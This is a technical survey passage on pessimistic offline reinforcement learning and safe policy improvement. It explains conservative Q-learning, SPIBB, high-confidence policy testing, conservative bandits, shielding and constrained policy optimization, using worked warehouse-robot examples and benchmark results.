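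Jin and colleagues require the data to come from the same decision problem, but let whoever collected it choose actions in any way, even adversarially. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, there is such a problem and a dataset for which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the same sum, without the multiplier in front of the penalty.

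However, the multiplier is large. It is of order $dH$ times a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of features, or the number of state-action pairs in a table. With 100 pairs and 10 steps, $dH$ is 1,000. Even without the constant and the logarithm, the penalty $1000/\sqrt{N}$ exceeds 10, the largest possible value, until a pair has 10,000 records at a given step. Until then, the algorithm gives the pair a value of 0. Using a separate part of the data for each step reduces the factor $d$ to $\sqrt d$ and the threshold to 100 records, but each step then has only a tenth of the data.

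Penalties that use the observed variance are smaller than those that assume the worst case. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty of about $H/\sqrt n$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of samples, with one that replaces $H$ by the estimated standard deviation of the reward plus the next value. The first assumes that outcomes vary as much as they could. Over 100 steps, if the standard deviation is 5, the second penalty is 20 times smaller. With this penalty, the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy depends on how rare the optimal policy's choices are in the data and how variable their outcomes are.

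When states are stored in a table, the agent can calculate its uncertainty from visit counts. A neural network that works from camera images almost never receives the same state twice, so it can't rely on counts. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of Q-functions and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues argue that loose estimates can still encourage useful exploration online, but that offline learning needs much more accurate ones. An offline agent seeks out the actions whose uncertainty it has underestimated. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not need to measure uncertainty.

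### How conservative Q-learning changes the estimates

Ordinary training fits $Q(s,a)$ to a target $y(s,a)$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CQL adds two terms and minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

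Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy estimated from it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution $\mu$ is usually the learned policy or an approximation to it.

Minimising the expectation under $\mu$ lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours. The expectation under $\pi_\beta$ has a minus sign, so minimising the objective raises the values of actions in the data. If an action is equally likely under $\mu$ and $\pi_\beta$, the two effects cancel. The squared error pulls every value back towards its target, most strongly where there is the most data.

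In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(\mu-\pi_\beta) + \pi_\beta(Q-y) = 0$ for each action, and therefore

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An action that is ten times as common under $\mu$ as in the data loses $9\alpha$. An action that $\mu$ never takes *gains* $\alpha$.

No steps follow the robot's choice between two routes, so the target is the average recorded reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a $\mu$ that gives each route a probability of one half, the values are as follows.

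| | Share of data | True value | Raw estimate | $\mu/\pi_\beta$ | CQL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle (A) | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Shortcut (B) | 5% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Policy that picks each half the time | | 0.85 | 1.15 | | 0.72 |

CQL now correctly ranks the aisle above the shortcut. It also estimates the value of the fifty-fifty policy at 0.72, below the true 0.85, whereas the raw estimates gave 1.15. But its estimate of 1.05 for the aisle is too high, so it can't be treated as a guaranteed minimum. The usual version of CQL bounds the expected value of a policy, and its estimates for individual actions can still be too high.

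The bound also applies only to the policy used as $\mu$. The greedy policy for these estimates always takes the aisle, and CQL's estimate of its value is 1.05, above the true value of 1.0.

### What the theorems require

Theorem 3.1 in the CQL paper covers a simpler version of the objective, without the term that raises values on the data. If $\alpha$ is large enough, with high probability the estimate lies below the true Q-value for *every* action in every state of the dataset. In the example, this version subtracts $\alpha\mu/\pi_\beta$ and gives 0.95 for the aisle and 0.30 for the shortcut, both below the true Q-values.

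Kumar and colleagues prove this for a table of values. They assume that $\mu$ takes only actions that the behaviour policy also takes, and that the errors in recorded rewards and transition frequencies shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty must also outweigh the sampling error. Their proof further requires $\mu$ to give every action some probability, though the theorem does not state this condition. If $\mu$ never takes the shortcut, the shortcut's penalty is zero for any $\alpha$, and its estimated value stays at 1.3.

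Theorem 3.2 covers the usual objective, with $\mu$ equal to the policy $\pi$ under evaluation. The amount of pessimism in a state depends on

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

The right-hand form shows that $D(s)$ is never negative, and that it is zero only if the policy matches the behaviour policy in that state. With high probability, the estimated value of the policy satisfies

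$$\hat V^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^\pi(s) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t)\Big]$$

where $e(s)$ is a limit on the sampling error in state $s$. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the pessimism to outweigh the sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound in every state of the dataset.

For the fifty-fifty policy, $D$ is about 4.26 and the raw estimate is 0.30 too high, so any $\alpha$ above about 0.07 is enough to offset the error. A policy closer to the behaviour policy has a smaller $D$ and may need a larger $\alpha$. For the behaviour policy, the penalty is zero, so no $\alpha$ can offset the sampling error.

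When values are stored in a table, the term that raises values on the data adds the same $\alpha$ to every action at every step. Over an endless run that comes to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 points with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The ranking of actions does not change, so the term's only benefit here is a tighter bound. Kumar and colleagues also prove that $\pi_\beta$ is the only distribution that works in this term for all policies, because any other would leave some policy overvalued even without sampling error.

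To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has some frequency in the data at every recorded state. This leaves out actions that never occur, which are a main reason for using pessimism. For such an action, no squared-error term counteracts the penalty, so with a tabular value function the objective would push the value towards minus infinity. They suggest clamping values to a finite range. They extend the lower bound to linear functions, and to neural networks under an approximation that treats each small training step as linear, but leave the general case for deep networks open.

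### When the policy changes during training

Both theorems concern the evaluation of a fixed policy, but CQL also has to improve the policy. In the example, using the greedy policy as $\mu$ and updating it after every round fails immediately. Once the greedy policy always takes the aisle, $\mu$ gives the shortcut no probability, so the next round *raises* the shortcut's value to 1.4 and sets the aisle's to 0.99. The agent switches to the shortcut, then back to the aisle a round later.

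The common version of CQL uses a softer choice in which $\mu(a|s)$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The term that lowers values then becomes $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum. In the example, the values settle at about 1.04 for the aisle and 0.61 for the shortcut, and $\mu$ takes the aisle about 60 per cent of the time. The estimated value of that policy is 0.87, just below the true 0.88. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the lower bound still holds if the trained policy stays close enough to this soft policy, so they train the policy with a smaller learning rate than the Q-function.

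Theorem 3.6 compares the result with the behaviour policy. It starts from the fact that maximising the CQL value is equivalent to maximising

$$J(\pi,\hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\hat M}}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $\hat M$ is the decision problem that the recorded frequencies imply, and the average is over the states that $\pi$ would visit in it. So although CQL penalises values, it also discourages the policy from moving far from the data, without an explicit constraint.

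With high probability, the policy that maximises this expression earns at least the behaviour policy's expected reward minus $\zeta$. The quantity $\zeta$ is a sampling error minus the improvement in $\hat M$. With $n(s)$ records in state $s$ and $|A|$ actions, the sampling error is

$$2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max} C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{n(s)}}\,\sqrt{D(s)+1}\right]$$

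Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $C_r$ and $C_T$ are constants that depend on how reliably the data reveal rewards and transitions.

This sampling error is very large for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, two actions, and both constants generously set to 1, even a policy with $D = 0$ needs about 80,000 records for every visited state before the sampling error falls below 100, the largest value any policy could have. Such a policy is the behaviour policy, so its true loss is zero. For realistic datasets, the theorem helps to explain why more data and smaller departures from the behaviour policy reduce the risk, but it seldom guarantees an improvement.

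The penalty in CQL also differs from a lower confidence bound because it depends on the *ratio* of probabilities, not on the number of records. Suppose the robot's log grew to 100 million trips with the same 95 to 5 split, and the shortcut turned out to be worth 1.2. A lower confidence bound would subtract almost nothing, so the robot would take the shortcut. CQL with the same $\mu$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ would still subtract 0.9, so the robot would take the aisle. Kumar and colleagues note that the necessary $\alpha$ falls as data accumulate, and they describe a variant that divides the penalty by the count, but in the standard version someone has to tune $\alpha$.

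### The original experiments

To check the lower bound, Kumar and colleagues compared the value each method predicted for its policy with the discounted reward the policy earned. They used three datasets for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On hopper-medium, which comes from a partly trained policy, the prediction was 7.48 below the actual reward for CQL and 156.70 below it for the version that bounds every action. The raising term therefore made the estimate much tighter in practice, too.

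Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of two Q-functions overestimated the value on hopper-medium by 26 trillion in this test, and an ensemble of 20 still overestimated it by 885,000. BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy near the behaviour policy, overestimated it by only 4.32, a smaller error than CQL's, but overestimated the value on hopper-mixed by 1,399. CQL's average prediction was too low on all three datasets, as intended. This result supports a weaker claim than Theorem 3.2, because an average over states can be too low while the estimates for some states are too high.

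Kumar and colleagues also compared the estimated values of recorded actions with the highest value among random ones. On a dataset from an expert policy, BEAR's Q-function assigned a higher value to the best random action than to the recorded action, the gap grew during training, and performance eventually deteriorated. CQL generally assigned higher values to the recorded actions and did not show this decline. Keeping the policy near the data evidently does not stop a network from assigning high values to actions outside the data.

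The following scores are from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions, and the earlier methods are BEAR and two versions of a similar method, BRAC.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert data | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
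| Hopper, partly trained and expert data | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL outperformed the earlier methods by the most on mixed datasets and in the mazes, where a good policy has to combine parts of different recorded runs. But plain imitation matched it on the mixed hopper data and beat it on the cloned pen data. On five Atari games, CQL was far ahead with 1 per cent of the recorded data, scoring 14,012 on Q\*bert against 384 for the best alternative. With 10 per cent of the data, another method beat it on two of the five games.

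### Pessimism inside a learned model

CQL trains its Q-function only on states in the dataset, so it offers little protection once the learned policy reaches a state outside it. Model-based methods learn a model that predicts the next state and reward, and train the policy partly on simulated runs, which can include states outside the dataset. The model may be badly wrong in those states, and a policy trained on it will tend to exploit its errors.

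Jin and colleagues count two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, as pessimistic versions of this approach. MOPO, from Yu and colleagues, trains the policy on the reward $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from Kidambi and colleagues, trains several models and classifies a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions disagree too much. Reaching an unknown pair ends the simulated run with a large penalty. If the models disagree about what happens beyond the loading bay door, MOPO still lets the warehouse robot go through when the expected reward outweighs the penalty, while MOReL effectively rules it out.

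For both methods, the value in the penalised model is a lower bound on the real value, up to estimation error, if the measure of uncertainty is accurate. Uncertainty is hard to measure accurately, which is why Kumar and colleagues avoided measuring it in CQL. COMBO, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines a learned model with the CQL penalty. It lowers value estimates for simulated states and actions and raises them for recorded ones. COMBO therefore needs no error estimate, but users must still choose a penalty strength, as in CQL.

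### Where conservative Q-learning stands now

By 2026, CQL was a standard baseline, but it scored well below the best methods on D4RL, the most common benchmark. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists published scores for nine D4RL datasets, all from simulated hopping, walking and running.

| Method | Main safeguard against unsupported actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Imitates the recorded actions | 50.4 |
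| CQL | Lowers values under the learned policy | 78.3 |
| IQL | Learns values from recorded actions only | 81.6 |
| ReBRAC | Penalises distance from the recorded actions | 89.7 |
| EDAC | Uses the lowest estimate from a diverse ensemble | 92.9 |

Upadhyay took these scores from earlier reports and did not rerun the methods, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gaps. The average also leaves out the mazes, where CQL originally had one of its largest advantages.

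EDAC relies on an ensemble, the approach that badly overestimated values in Kumar and colleagues' test, but it adds a term that keeps the Q-functions from becoming too similar. On hopper-medium it scored 101.7, against 59.1 for CQL and 40.8 for SAC-N, which uses a large ensemble without that term. This suggests that the 2020 failures came from poor uncertainty estimates, and that lower confidence bounds can work with neural networks if the ensemble is good enough. However, Upadhyay estimates that EDAC needs almost five times as much memory as IQL.

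Upadhyay's own method, UNIQ, starts from IQL and makes the value estimates more pessimistic in states where an ensemble disagrees. Its reported average is 85.2. Its hopper-medium-replay result deserves caution because the reported average over three runs is 101.6, but a separate test gives 59.3 for the first run. Unless that test used different settings, the other two runs would have to average about 123.

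Other researchers still build on CQL itself. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite six follow-ups from 2021 to 2024 that try to make CQL less pessimistic, often with extra networks or a separate estimate of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh change only the training target. CQL normally computes this target from one recorded reward and its own estimate of the next state's value. Their version follows the recorded run for several steps, so more of the target comes from rewards the behaviour policy received.

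Without a correction for the policy that chose those steps, the learned values move towards those of the behaviour policy. Researchers have criticised this bias in online learning, but Kim and Oh treat it as an advantage offline, because a milder penalty then suffices. In the limit, the method evaluates a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Kim and Oh report that their method consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL and is less sensitive to $\alpha$ than CQL. However, their lower bound applies to the value of the mixture, so it does not directly bound the value of the learned policy.

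## Guaranteeing performance no worse than a known policy

Before the warehouse replaces a program that delivers 80 parcels a day, its managers will want some assurance that the new policy delivers at least 80, or nearly. Small updates do not provide it, because a policy can improve at every step and still stay below 80. Methods for "safe policy improvement" take the existing program as a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and look for a new policy that satisfies

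$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\zeta$ is the shortfall designers tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance of error they accept. The CQL theorem that compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy has the same form. Designers can also pursue this goal more directly by testing a candidate policy before deploying it, letting it depart from the baseline only where data are plentiful, or limiting the exploration of an agent that learns while deployed.

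### Testing a policy before deploying it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that returns either a policy or the message "no solution found". The user chooses both the performance floor and a probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$.

The hard part is estimating how well a policy would do before it has ever run. Thomas and colleagues use importance sampling, which multiplies the total reward of each recorded run by a weight. To get the weight, they divide the candidate policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the baseline's at each step, then multiply these ratios together. If the baseline takes the shortcut on 5 per cent of trips and the candidate on 50 per cent, each recorded shortcut multiplies a run's weight by 10, and each trip through the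 aisle multiplies it by about 0.53. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but a few runs with very large weights can dominate it.

The algorithm uses these weighted rewards to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and accepts the candidate only if the bound reaches the floor. A concentration inequality gives an exact guarantee but a very cautious bound. A *t*-test or a bootstrap (which resamples the data) needs fewer runs, but its error rate can exceed $\delta$.

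The algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate and keeps the rest for a single test. Testing two candidates on the same data could double the chance of wrongly approving one. The chance of error also grows with repeated use. The original paper bounded the probability of any error over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$, but Thomas's *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017) corrects this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing from then on. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for repeated use also tests later candidates on data that helped to select them, so even with the concentration inequality, its exact guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

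They tried the method with $\delta = 0.05$ on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. With the exact bound, the method produced an improved policy from 900 runs, or from 400 when they used cross-validation to guard against overfitting. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 runs were enough. The method approved a policy below the floor in fewer than 0.6 per cent of trials, so its tests were much stricter than they needed to be. By comparison, conservative policy iteration needed more runs than the researchers' plots covered to make a single certified change on a 4-by-4 grid.

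The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, so a log from a quiet month may be a poor guide to performance in a busy December. The guarantee also applies to the floor rather than the baseline. In the experiments, the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and if that estimate is too low, a worse policy can pass. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ limits the chance of approving a candidate that is below the floor to 5 per cent, but this does not mean that 95 per cent of approved policies are good. If 1,000 warehouses each test a candidate below the floor, the expected number of approvals is up to 50, and all of them are mistakes.

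### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Importance sampling works badly for long tasks, because the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids importance sampling by restricting the new policy. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the dataset. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability in that state all goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

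Suppose the baseline takes the main aisle on 65 per cent of trips, a side aisle on 30 per cent and the shortcut on 5 per cent, and the log of 100 trips has the same proportions. The recorded averages are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB leaves the shortcut at 5 per cent, although its average is the highest, and moves the other 95 per cent to the side aisle.

Laroche and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall $\zeta$ for a finite problem, a known baseline and data that the baseline collected. With confidence $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

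$$4V_{\max}\,\frac{\sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; G, \qquad L = |S|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $G$ is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the model estimated from the data. One of the paper's test problems is a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a total reward of at most 1. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 20, which is used in one experiment, the first term is about 128. The theorem's bound on the loss is therefore more than a hundred times the largest possible loss. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each state-action pair.

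Later work has tightened the bound, but not by enough. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), Engelen, Pérez and Suilen give the best bound they know of, which would still require about 13 million on the same grid. They note that researchers usually set the threshold by hand instead of using the value the theory requires.

Engelen and colleagues' remedy is to get more out of the data. For example, if a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability in five places, four records from each place can be pooled into a sample of twenty. A second technique removes actions before learning starts, by comparing the best and worst outcomes each action could have under any probabilities. They report that these techniques make SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude. The techniques require knowing in advance which probabilities are equal,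 or at least which transitions can occur.

Although the bound was too loose to guarantee anything useful, SPIBB did well in the original experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged the results of the worst 1 per cent of runs. On the grid, ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except when the threshold was low and the dataset held only ten recorded runs.

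A method that maximised the worst-case reward over all plausible models did even worse than ordinary learning. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and ignored the goal. Maximising worst-case total reward can favour such a policy because there is little uncertainty about its results. SPIBB limits this drift because it keeps the baseline's behaviour where data are scarce.

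How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. On random problems with a very good baseline, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a bad baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data. In a simulated helicopter task that required a neural network, standard DQN ended up below the baseline, while SPIBB improved on it even in the worst 10 per cent of runs once the threshold was at least 8. The version of SPIBB used in the helicopter task replaces exact counts with a measure of how similar the recorded states are, so the theorem does not cover it.

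Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. This variant lacks the guarantee, yet it was usually safer and performed better. Its advantage disappeared when a random policy collected the data, probably because the variant had benefited from the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions.

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend safe policy improvement beyond fixed datasets and tabular methods. Their agent learns online with a neural network and a learned model of the environment, and each update must stay in a neighbourhood of the current policy. They prove steady improvement under their assumptions and report results that match or exceed PPO's on 57 Atari games. The guarantee is relative to the agent's current policy, not to a program already in use.

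### A budget for exploration

An agent that learns while it works has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them will be worse than the baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in its simplest form, a bandit problem, which has no states. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The paper's example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time.

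If the baseline arm has a mean reward of $\mu_0$ per round and the company tolerates losing a fraction $\alpha$ of this reward, the expected rewards of the chosen arms must total at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$ after every round $t$. The learner's budget is the amount by which this total exceeds the floor. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the floor rises by 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget.

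After 100 baseline rounds, the learner has a total reward of 50, which is 5 above the floor of 45. The floor rises by 0.45 each round. The learner can therefore explore for 11 rounds even if they yield no reward, since the floor would then be 49.95. A twelfth such round would raise the floor to 50.4, above the learner's total. If the new arm yields 0.4 on average, the margin of 5 lasts for 100 rounds, and an arm that yields 0.45 or more does not reduce the margin.

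The learner does not know a new arm's reward, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, combines optimism and pessimism. It selects the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary exploring algorithm would, then calculates a lower bound on the budget that would remain after playing that arm. If this bound is negative, it plays the baseline instead. Since the algorithm counts an untested arm's reward as zero in this calculation, it cannot explore until round 10 in the example.

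With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round. The proof assumes that each arm's average reward stays fixed, that the random noise is not too heavy-tailed, and that the company knows $\mu_0$. A modified version estimates $\mu_0$ instead and performs almost as well. The floor applies to *expected* rewards, so the company's actual revenue can still fall below it by chance.

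Staying above the floor increases regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. A simple alternative first builds up a large enough budget and then explores freely, but its worst-case regret is about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times the usual, or 20 times in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds a term proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of new arms, and this term grows only logarithmically with time. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case, even if it has to meet the floor only at the end.

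The added term can still dominate the regret bound for a long time. In the experiments, the average reward per round was 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for one new arm and 0.4 for three others. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an error probability of one in 10,000, the explicit bound on regret after 10,000 rounds is about 6,500, while a learner that never explored would have a regret of only 1,000. After 100,000 rounds, with the error probability reduced to one in 100,000, the bound is about 7,500, which is finally lower than the regret of 10,000 from never exploring.

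A cumulative floor also lets the learner perform very badly for a long period after enough rounds at the baseline. After 10,000 baseline rounds, the budget of 500 would cover 1,111 consecutive rounds with no reward. A company may be able to tolerate that if it has saved the money, but a hospital could not justify a month of poor treatment by pointing to the good year before it. Other researchers have therefore varied how often the floor applies.

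- *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also considers a looser rule that checks it only at set times, such as every few days.
- *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies it to every episode separately, so good early episodes cannot pay for a bad one later.
- *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it in every round. The learner in the example could then never play an arm that pays less than 0.45, whatever it had saved. Rewards in this setting are linear in known features, so the learner can discover something about one action by trying a similar one.

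### When exploration changes the state

In a bandit problem, returning to the baseline always rebuilds the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) explains why this fails when actions affect the state. If the warehouse robot drains its battery exploring a distant corner, it cannot immediately earn what the baseline would have earned by staying near the shelves. An action can also look acceptable for one step but lead to a state from which the agent cannot get back above the floor.

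Garcelon and colleagues require that, at every step, the expected reward of the policies the agent has used so far be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state. They use expected rather than actual rewards because even the best policy could miss such a floor by chance. Their algorithm proposes an optimistic policy and evaluates it pessimistically before using it. If the pessimistic total is too low, the agent follows the baseline for that episode.

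The algorithm meets the condition throughout with probability at least $1-2\delta/5$, which is 98 per cent for $\delta = 0.05$. Its regret after $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt T$, as it would without the constraint. However, the agent may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows as $\sqrt T$, whereas in the bandit case that number is constant up to logarithmic factors. When the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the problem again resembles a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

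In an inventory problem with room for six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative algorithm never broke the condition. The unconstrained version learned faster but broke it often in the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

The proof requires the baseline's long-run performance to be known, though Garcelon and colleagues describe a more pessimistic version without this requirement. A more serious assumption is that every policy can eventually reach every state from every other. The theory therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs and breaking, although many people would want a cautious algorithm to prevent such accidents. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary.

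### When the baseline is dangerous

All these guarantees assume that the baseline performs acceptably. Suppose the warehouse's program speeds past a blind corner on 2 per cent of its trips, and the log contains only five such cases. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps the rate at 2 per cent. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), the version with a proven guarantee leaves such probabilities unchanged whatever the estimated values are. It would therefore keep speeding past the corner at the same rate even if all five cases had ended in a collision and the reward function penalized collisions heavily. The variant that is allowed to make rare actions less likely could stop the speeding, but it has no guarantee.

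Testing does not solve the problem. If the reward counts only parcels, a candidate that dashes more often may pass the test more easily. If no candidate passes, the warehouse keeps using the dangerous program. A conservative explorer also returns to that program whenever its budget runs low. In each case, people can continue to get hurt even though the guarantee holds.

Limiting harm requires a separate constraint. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes a baseline constraint, which restricts the learning algorithm, from a constrained Markov decision process, which restricts the optimal policy through signals that may be unrelated to reward. For example, a collision limit below the baseline policy's collision rate would rule that policy out.

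Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes that the baseline is safe but does not guarantee safety. They add a shield, which removes actions that could make it too difficult to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. They use the dataset to calculate an interval for every transition probability and judge each action by the worst probabilities within those intervals.

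The shield treats rare actions in almost the opposite way from SPIBB. If the designers divide an error probability of 0.05 among 100 transitions, five records give an interval of plus or minus 0.91, so the worst case for a dash past the corner is almost certain harm. The shield therefore removes the dash if a safer action is available. It applies the same caution to harmless actions that *could* lead to an unsafe state, and needs about 41,500 records without an accident to certify that such an action is 99 per cent safe in a single step.

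Galesloot and colleagues assume the designers can identify the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible. The shield also does not account for risks already taken. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it can allow an action with a 4 per cent risk of harm as long as a safe continuation exists, and then allow another. Ten such actions in a row leave only a 66 per cent chance of avoiding harm. On four benchmark problems, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

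The improvement guarantee applies only to the problem that remains after the shield removes actions. If the program needs to dash past the corner to deliver 80 parcels, a shielded policy may deliver fewer, and more data won't make the original floor compatible with the safety requirement.

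## Applying conservatism to safety constraints

A limit on collisions is only useful if the agent can estimate how dangerous its actions are, and that estimate can be as wrong as an estimate of reward. An agent that overestimates an action's reward gets less than it expected, but one that underestimates an action's danger has accidents. A pessimistic agent should therefore use a low estimate of reward and a high estimate of danger.

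Suppose the warehouse robot's log holds 95 trips through the aisle and 5 through the shortcut, all without a collision. The recorded collision rate is zero for both routes. But if the trips are independent, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent in the aisle and about 45 per cent in the shortcut, at 95 per cent confidence. A robot that compares these upper limits stays in the aisle. A low estimate of reward would not help if the reward doesn't account for collisions.

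### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, extends TRPO's small updates to problems with a cost limit. The agent cannot measure the cost of a policy it has not yet run, so it predicts that cost from the states the old policy visited. Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le \kappa$$

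and keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy $\pi_k$ within $\delta$. The cost advantage $A_C$ is the extra expected cost of an action compared with the policy's average choice. Suppose the robot's expected cost is 4, the limit $\kappa$ is 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A candidate with an average cost advantage of 0.008 has a predicted cost of 4.8 and is acceptable. At 0.02 the prediction is 6, and the update rules the candidate out.

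The prediction ignores how the visits will change, as TRPO's surrogate does for reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost exceeds it by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies. Here $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. An average KL divergence of $\delta$ limits that distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so after an update

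$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A similar bound limits the loss of reward. Both bounds use the *average* KL divergence, which practical trust-region algorithms control, whereas TRPO's original improvement bound uses the largest divergence in any state.

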